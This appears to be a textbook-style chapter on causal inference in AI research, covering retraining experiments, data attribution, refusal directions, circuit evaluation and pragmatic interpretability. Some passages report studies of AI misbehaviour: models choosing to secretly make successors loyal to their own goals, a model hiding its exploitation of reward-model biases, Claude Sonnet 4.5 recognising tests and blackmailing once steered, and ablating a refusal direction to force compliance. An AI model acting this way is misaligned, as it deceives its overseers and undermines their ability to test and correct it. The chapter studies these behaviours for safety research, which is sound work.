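A researcher can look at the activations as well as the answers. If a polite harmful request produces activations like those of ordinary harmful requests, the network is probably using a mechanism it already had. Activations between the two usual groups suggest extrapolation. Real cases will often be less clear, because two concepts seldom go together without exception in a large language model's training data, and a few exceptions may have been enough to partly separate them. To find out whether more exceptions would have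 kept the concepts apart, researchers would have to retrain the network on different data.

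## Training as a cause of the network's behaviour

A finished network doesn't show which training data made it behave as it does, because its functions contain the trained weights as fixed numbers. Finding out what the weights would have been with different data requires changing the training set and retraining.

Let Y(D, s) be a measure of behaviour, such as how often a network refuses requests, after training on dataset D with random seed s. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. The effect of using D₁ instead of D₀ is

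effect = average over s of Y(D₁, s) − average over s of Y(D₀, s).

The effect must be averaged over seeds because networks trained on the same data with different seeds also behave differently. If the software is fully deterministic, comparing two runs with the same seed gives the exact effect for that seed, just as a patch gives the exact effect on one prompt, but the effect may differ for another seed.

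### Two kinds of document that always appear together

Suppose developers train a chatbot on text from a forum where every rude joke gets an insulting reply. The table gives invented rates at which the chatbot insults its users, averaged over many seeds.

| Forum text in the training data | Rate of insults |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Jokes only | 12% |
| Replies only | 40% |
| Both | 45% |

Developers who compare only training with the forum and training without it see a rise of 35 points, but they can't tell how much of it comes from the jokes and how much from the replies. They would see the same rise if jokes alone gave 40% and replies alone gave 12%. Studying the finished chatbot more closely would not help, because it never learned from one without the other.

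The developers can separate the effects of the jokes and the replies by training four versions of the network. The rate is 10% with neither, 12% with only the jokes, 40% with only the replies and 45% with both. The jokes alone add 2 points and the replies alone add 30, but together they add 35, so the interaction effect is 3 points. Because the jokes add 5 points when the replies are also present, there is still no single answer to how many of the 35 points are due to the jokes. Splitting the interaction equally would give the jokes 3.5 points, but that is a convention. The developers can still see that deleting only the replies would lower the rate from 45% to 12%.

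Detecting small effects takes many training runs. If the rate has a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, one run with the forum and one without would be enough to reveal the 35-point difference. The developers would need 29 seeds for each of the four versions, or 116 training runs, for the 3-point interaction to be twice its standard error.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

In 2022, retraining large language models for such experiments was highly impractical. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues instead used existing models in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), much as the hospital in the drug example used its records. They wanted to know whether models answer factual questions by choosing words that often appear near the subject. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" because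 the two names often occur together.

They drew a causal graph of how facts, phrasings and word counts lead to the training text and to the model's answer. They used the graph to choose which variables to adjust for, and applied the same formula as in the hospital example. For each subject, they then compared the answer that occurs with it most often to the one that occurs with it second most often. For example, "Safari" appeared in 269 sentences with "Apple" and 256 with "Google".

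If an answer was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text, this raised the chance that BERT-base would predict it by 18.5 percentage points. Being the most frequent answer for that type of sentence raised the chance by 12.4 points, and having the exact sentence in the training text raised it by 3.0 points.

These figures are causal effects only if there is no unmeasured confounding, which Elazar and colleagues call a "strong and untestable assumption". One possible confounder is the sound of a name. A model might guess that Enrico Fermi was born in Rome because his name sounds Italian, and texts about Italians also mention Rome often. The researchers found effects in all 32 models they studied, including 25 versions of BERT with different seeds. The effects are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one seed, but this doesn't rule out confounding, because all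 25 versions learned from the same text.

### Retraining on different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models on data that differed mainly in what it said about AI. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. They based some scenarios on articles and others on textbooks.

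| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Other language models had written them to match the article scenarios but not the textbook ones. The fall from 40% to 6% therefore shows that the positive documents had an effect beyond the situations they described.

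Each row comes from a single network, and the error bars cover different wordings of the prompt, not different seeds. The choice of seed might explain the 6-point rise, but is unlikely to explain the 36-point fall. The filter removed both stories about evil machines and neutral discussion of AI, so the second row can't show which removal mattered, just as the forum comparison could not separate jokes from replies.

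All four models then went through the same post-training, which teaches a model to hold conversations and follow instructions. The positive documents still helped, but the model trained on documents about AI behaving badly made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Unless the random seed explains this difference, the documents about bad behaviour raised the rate of misaligned choices before post-training and lowered it afterwards.

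### One passage at one training step

The effect of a single passage can also depend on when someone measures it. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch 32 times, with eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage about a real stand-in drummer for the Beatles, a passage about an invented pianist, or random characters. In the fourth, they kept the original row. For each seed, all four runs had identical weights until that step, so the row was the only cause of any later difference.

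Fifty steps later, the networks trained on the pianist passage predicted it better than those trained on the drummer passage, and vice versa. The advantage was 0.039 nats per token for the pianist passage and 0.044 for the drummer passage, or about a 4% higher probability for the average token. It appeared with all eight seeds for both passages.

At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either advantage. For the pianist, this is good evidence that the effect faded, because they could probably have detected an advantage of 0.025. For the drummer, the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 0.079, so an advantage of 0.044 might have persisted unnoticed.

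The difference in weights, by contrast, grew during training. Fifty steps after the replacement, the distance between the weights of a network with a new row and those of its unchanged twin was 0.4% of the distance between networks with different seeds. By the end of training, it was 44%. Random characters moved the weights about as far as either passage did, so this distance is a poor measure of what a network learned from the text.

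The early measurement can show whether a network can learn from one reading, but we need the final one to explain why the finished network behaves as it does. The result may also be specific to one early reading in a small network. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted the answers to benchmark questions into the training data of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the end of training, the model scored about 1 percentage point too high on questions it had seen four times, and 19 points too high on those it had seen 144 times.

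The comparison between the two passages also shows that leaving out a training example, like ablating a head, involves choosing a replacement. Speck and Shepard compared two networks with new rows because a new row differed from the original in all 1,024 tokens, not only in the passage. Tice and colleagues replaced the documents they filtered out with repeats of others. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing it are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't carry over to the others.

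### Data attribution and its checks

Data attribution methods give each training example a score for its influence on a model's output. Most avoid retraining by using approximations. The classic one is the influence function,

influence = −∇L(training example)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(test example),

where L is the loss (the size of the prediction error), each ∇L shows how the loss on an example responds to small changes in the weights, and H describes how the training loss curves. The result estimates how the test loss would change if the training example counted slightly more.

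The most direct check is to remove the example and retrain, but this takes at least one training run per example. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, note that even approximate checks require hundreds of runs. The standard one is the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. For each subset, add up the scores of its examples to predict the model's output.
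3. Train on each subset with several seeds and average the actual outputs.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and these averages.

If a method predicts the order of the outputs perfectly, its LDS should be 1. In practice, it would score less because an average over a few seeds still contains random variation. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, derive the size of this error for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which in their tests was close to the rank correlation. If ρ is the correlation without seed noise and R is the number of runs per subset, the expected result is

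ρ_R = ρ / √(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. Vary and colleagues estimated λ from large banks of retrained models. The last two columns apply their formula to a perfect method, with ρ = 1.

| Task | λ | Highest score with 1 run per subset | Highest score with 5 runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
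| Judging whether a sentence answers a question | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

For the image task, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would therefore score only about 0.24 with one run per subset. Testing more subsets would not raise the score, because each new result would be just as noisy. The two language tasks may look easier partly because every run started from the same pretrained model, so the variation between runs does not include the randomness of pretraining.

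With at least two seeds per subset, researchers can estimate the seed variance and correct for it. With this correction, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer runs. The check still takes a lot of compute. Their image bank alone contains 300 subsets with 40 seeds each, or 12,000 trained networks. A good LDS also applies to random halves of the data and doesn't guarantee that any single example's score is right.

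Acting on attribution scores can change a model's behaviour less than developers expect. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who tried to make a small language model less toxic. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the highest attribution scores for toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The scores partly reflected shared function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. A refined method that scored individual tokens and penalised the worst clusters during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Jiao and colleagues found that simpler methods, such as asking a language model to classify the documents, sometimes did as well as attribution.

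### Pretraining or finetuning?

Developers often want to know which stage of training produced a behaviour, rather than which document. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied this for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instructions that other developers had used to finetune them, and trained all four combinations of model and instruction set with three seeds each.

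The models' patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the instructions. Grouping the results by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping them by instructions scored 0.028, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well separated the groups are. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably. The pretrained model also mattered more in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had finetuned.

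This is reasonable evidence that the biases depend more on what precedes finetuning than on finetuning itself, but it doesn't show that the pretraining data caused them. OLMo and T5 also differ in size, architecture and training objective, so the experiment changed all of these along with the data. Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much the instructions could change. The Llama and Mistral versions did not have this limitation, but nobody had finetuned them under controlled conditions.

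### Data that speed up the formation of a head

Researchers have also traced internal components to training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the origin of induction heads in training data. They used a version of the influence function that estimates a document's effect on one head instead of on the model's loss. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B".

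They then retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters over the period when these heads form. Leaving out the most influential documents, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those documents made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random documents had little effect. Many of the influential documents contained highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML code.

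But the heads eventually became about equally strong either way. They kept developing even when the researchers left out 95% of the training examples during part of this period. The influential documents therefore affected how fast the heads formed, not whether they did. This resembles the redundant causes inside networks, because many other documents could have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues also found that altering the data changed in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, together with the heads. They take this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability. This evidence is weakened because repetitive documents might improve both separately, which would make the data a confounder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible. Ablating the heads in the finished model tests more directly whether the model relies on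 them.

### What access to the whole training process would settle

Someone with the training data, code, seeds and enough computing power could measure how any specified change to the data affects any specified behaviour. They could separate the effects of the forum's jokes from those of its replies, and test whether more exceptions in the data would have kept a network from merging two concepts. These measurements would not determine how to divide an interaction between two causes, or which replacement for a document is the right one.

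Computing time is the main obstacle to testing how kinds of training document combine to affect a model. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor for AI training. At that rate, testing all four combinations of two kinds of document, with eight seeds for each combination, would take 640,000 hours. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten kinds with the same number of seeds would take about 164 million hours.

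Changing only the last part of training takes less compute, because all versions can start from the same saved network. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their positive documents by adding them only in the final 10% of pretraining. But this method measures the effect of late documents, which may differ from the effect of the same documents spread throughout training.

Bordt and Pawelczyk saved computation by running ten experiments in a single training run. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the data. The method works only if no experiment affects the outcome of another. To check this, they briefly trained a partly finished model on the data from one experiment at a time and measured all ten outcomes. They found no significant effects of one experiment on another. The same check did find such effects between benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to an easy science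 test raised the score on a harder one by 6.2 points. The check is not conclusive, however, because brief extra training may miss interactions that build up over a full run.

The most common way to save money is to retrain small models and assume that larger ones respond similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this by training models of different sizes on ten datasets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the small ones used 175 times less computation. This was true even for some tasks on which the small models did no better than guessing, so a small model can help rank datasets for a task it can't do. For models that used 370 times less computation, the correlation was weaker on two of the six test sets, both made of factual questions.

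A correlation between losses doesn't show that an effect has the same size in both models, or that a particular behaviour will appear in both. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the effects of their changes generally grew with model size. When they added mathematics problems to the training data, only models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve such problems. A researcher who tested only their smallest model, with 179 million parameters, would have wrongly concluded that adding the problems had no effect on a model's ability to solve them.

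Small-scale retraining is therefore better at showing that some data can cause a behaviour than at showing that the same data would not cause it in a larger model. Repeating the experiment at several sizes shows whether the effect grows with model size, but the largest models in these two studies had 760 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Applying the results to much larger models still means assuming that the trend continues.

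## Control, prediction and claims about mechanism

Researchers use intervention studies to support three kinds of claim. A control claim is that a certain change to the network produces a certain behaviour. A prediction claim is that an account of the network correctly predicts its behaviour on new inputs. A mechanism claim is that the network produces the behaviour in a particular way. A successful patch is initial evidence for all three, but each needs different further evidence.

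### What a refusal direction can support

A refusal direction is the mean difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, researchers can remove it from an activation h by computing

h − (h · r) r.

Suppose the model then complies with most of the harmful requests it used to refuse.

"Removing r makes the model comply" is a control claim. To support it, the researchers should test requests they didn't use to find r, and check that removing a random direction doesn't work as well. They should also check that the model still gives sensible answers to other questions. They don't need to know what r represents, or whether any prompt could produce the altered activations.

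"The model refuses when h · r is above 2" is a prediction claim, so researchers can test it without intervening on the network. They need to test it on unfamiliar inputs, such as polite requests for help with a crime and harmless questions that sound alarming, like how to kill a process on a computer. They should fix the threshold in advance and compare the rule's predictions with those of a simpler method, such as checking for words on a list of alarming ones.

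The claim that the model detects harm, records it along r, and uses that record in later layers is a claim about mechanism. It needs evidence that r carries this information in ordinary runs, and evidence that rules out other explanations, such as that r represents rudeness or a general reluctance to answer.

A small network shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. Units A and B are both 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and unit C is always 0. The network refuses if B − C is above 0.6.

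| Unit | Does its activation predict refusal? | Can changing it stop a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes, by setting it to 0 |
| C | No | Yes, by setting it to 1 |

Only B is part of how the network normally refuses. Even passing both tests does not show that a direction is part of that mechanism, because the diagonal (1, −1)/√2 of A and C also passes them. The same illusion can mislead DAS.

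Joshi and colleagues make similar distinctions in *Position*. If changing a layer changes refusal, researchers can claim that effect for the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

### How papers word their claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers on circuits, patching, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would leave only one possible answer. Six discussed some of these assumptions, and the other four stated none. Eight used a validation score, such as the share of a behaviour that a circuit retains, as a full or partial substitute. The other two, one of them by Makelov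 and colleagues, were about how such scores can mislead.

Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person did all the coding, so these counts can't show how common the practice is. In a larger check, two people independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Their agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.56 for the type of claim a paper made and 0.26 for whether it disclosed its assumptions. Depending on how one resolves the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a validation score as causal support without stating assumptions.

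Again, no paper had a section on assumptions, but this adds almost nothing to the first result because abstracts don't normally have such sections. The ten papers that Lin and Liu examined more fully are better evidence, although some of them considered the problem without having such a section.

Joshi and colleagues coded 186 individual claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence. The survey therefore measures ambiguity as well as overclaiming. For example, a typical circuit study shows that ablating some components changes a behaviour on the prompts tested. If the paper says that the circuit "mediates" the behaviour, some readers will take this as shorthand for that result, while others will think the study has ruled out every other circuit.

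### A disclosure rule, applied to one study

Economists routinely judge causal claims by their stated assumptions. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt this habit, without necessarily adopting the economists' methods. Under their rule, authors who use causal language would have to:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
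3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if key assumptions are false.

They sketch how the rule would apply to Wang and colleagues' study of the IOI task, and later experiments make it possible to add the details. The estimand is the share of the logit difference, averaged over sentences from a stated set of templates, that remains when the researcher replaces every head outside the circuit with its average output. Wang and colleagues estimated this share at 87%.

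The claim that the circuit is how GPT-2 small does the task follows from this figure only if no head outside the circuit matters (completeness), the replacements activate only routes the network normally uses, and the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 even with the circuit intact, so the assumption that the circuit is complete fails for their kind of replacement. Wang and colleagues could still claim that their circuit retains most of the average logit difference under mean ablation, but not that they had found every head that matters.

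If the replacements did activate routes that are normally inactive, the 87% figure would still be correct for the altered network, but it would be weaker evidence about ordinary runs. If the logit difference were a poor measure, the circuit might match the network on average and still predict different names on particular sentences.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could satisfy the rule with boilerplate, so the requirement to test an assumption, or to say what would refute it, is more valuable than the separate section. Disclosure also can't cover problems that nobody has thought of yet. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways, but the paper Lin and Liu cite for that concern came out after Wang and colleagues' paper.

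### Does a circuit make the same mistakes?

An explanation of a network's behaviour should cover its errors as well as its successes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether circuits do this. It separates the prompts a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, then measures how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model in each group.

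On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the comparison used only the logits of the two names in each sentence. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher logit in 884 of 100,000 sentences. The table shows how often four circuits agreed with the model under mean ablation. Automatic search methods found the last three circuits.

| Circuit | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when the network is wrong |
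|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning, about 264 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The 26 heads retain 96% of the logit difference, which is very good by the usual measure. But they predict which name the network will choose slightly less accurately than a rule that always picks the right name. The heads agree with the network on about 98.8% of all sentences, while the rule would agree on 99.1%.

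The search methods compared each circuit with the network's full output, including its wrong answers, so they were not simply looking for circuits that got the task right. The rarity of errors in the data explains at most part of why the circuits reproduced right answers better than wrong ones. In one test on multiple-choice science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the network's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

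Near-ties explain more of the gap in agreement between errors and correct answers. A model's errors are often cases where two answers have nearly equal logits, so a slight distortion can change which is higher. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, several of the gaps on the science questions shrank. In one case, agreement on the correct answers fell to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. On the IOI task, however, the gaps remained for all four circuits.

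Zhang and colleagues then looked for what Wang and colleagues' circuit was missing. They restored the outputs of omitted heads at particular positions in the sentence, choosing those that reproduced more errors without losing many correct answers. On 26,000 new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the network's 225 errors, compared with 14.2% for the original. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random extensions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the logits towards the repeated name, by an amount that lost as many correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

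The extension recovered 137 errors, and many of them depended on which object was being given. Zhang and colleagues changed what the restored heads read at the object's position, as if the sentence had said "snack" instead of, say, "bone". The circuit then chose the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The familiar explanation of the task concerns only the names, so it gives no reason to expect the object to matter.

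As Zhang and colleagues say, reproducing errors is a necessary but not sufficient test of a mechanism claim. The whole network reproduces all its own errors without explaining them, and the extension needed 63 extra rules about which heads to restore where. The test is also useful outside circuits. Someone who explains refusal by a single direction should be able to predict which harmless questions the model will wrongly refuse and which harmful ones it will wrongly answer.

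### The case for pragmatic interpretability

Some of the researchers who developed these methods have stopped aiming for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this change. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which use today's models to stand in for a goal involving future ones.

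They argue, in part, that the usual measures of understanding had not been a useful guide. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how useful the improvement was. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

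They also argue that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. The researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases, so the 0% was no longer a reason to consider the model safe. The researchers showed this without a full account of the mechanism, and SAEs did no better than the simple vector.

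Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a newer example. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, whether or not the description is true.

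One test of the method used a model that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model had learned from invented documents that the programs which score AI answers share certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it exploited these biases while concealing that it did so. An AI agent audited the model and succeeded if its report established that the model had learned of the biases as a documented phenomenon. Auditors with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help.

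The absolute success rates seem low. According to the technology site Noqta (2026), auditors found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without them. When auditors could search only the pretraining text, where the invented documents were, a plain search worked well and NLAs added nothing.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading, although their general themes are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use them mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they check in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had decided, on little evidence, that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English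 but not the reply. This was a successful prediction about something outside the network, but they did not retrain the model without those examples to confirm the cause.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. It used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, but according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less of their misbehaviour. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text.

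The best argument for the pragmatists is that decisions such as whether to release a model can't wait for a complete account of the mechanism. Developers have to use whatever evidence improves the decision, and a claim about control or prediction may be enough.

### Does success on a proxy task carry over?

Joshi and colleagues see the pragmatic approach as compatible with causal inference, and argue that it needs causal inference to determine when success on a proxy task should generalise. A method can succeed on the proxy task for several reasons, and these may lead to different results in other settings. Its success can be expected to carry over to a new setting only if the evidence rules out the reasons that would make it fail there.

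The Sonnet 4.5 result shows the difficulty. Subtracting the vector may have removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested and revealed how it would otherwise behave, or it may have pushed the model towards misbehaviour directly. Either would explain the rise in misbehaviour from 0% to 8%, but only the first would make that rise evidence of how the model behaves without steering.

Stopping the model from mentioning tests is not enough to decide between the explanations. Nanda and colleagues report that, in one test scenario, several steering vectors stopped these mentions completely without leading the model to blackmail, while others did lead to blackmail. Testing the model without steering in more realistic scenarios would be a better check. If it misbehaved more often there too, the first explanation would become more likely.

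Nanda and colleagues accept that proxies can mislead, and say that ruling out side effects is a core difficulty of the steering experiment. They give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so would score perfectly on a test set full of them but miss strategic deception. They recommend continuing to look for ways the proxy could differ from the real goal, testing on different kinds of data, and replacing the proxy if it stops tracking the goal.

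They also see proxy tasks as a way to test explanations. If one direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply, and they count this prediction as a proxy task. They want to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by the same kind of result. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends such work, replies that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits.

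Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show how pragmatists can deal with rival explanations. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers varied three things that should affect that belief. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The awareness measured by the NLA generally changed as they had predicted, which makes it unlikely that the NLA's descriptions mention tests at random. The results are weaker evidence against the explanation that the descriptions respond to the style of test questions, because the comparison with real use and the rewriting also changed the style.

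The objection is correct, but addressing it doesn't require a full account of the mechanism. Researchers only have to rule out the rival explanations that would change the decision at hand. For example, a company that uses the refusal direction to flag harmful requests needs to know whether the direction responds to harm or to rudeness, but not which attention heads write to it.

Testing is harder when people are trying to evade the monitor, or when the decision concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. The company can't list every way the direction might stop tracking harm, and it can test only the ones it has thought of. Knowing how the model computes the direction could suggest more, but the company would still have to assume that an explanation of today's model applies to the next one. Lindsey does not yet consider tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be a primary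 line of defence.
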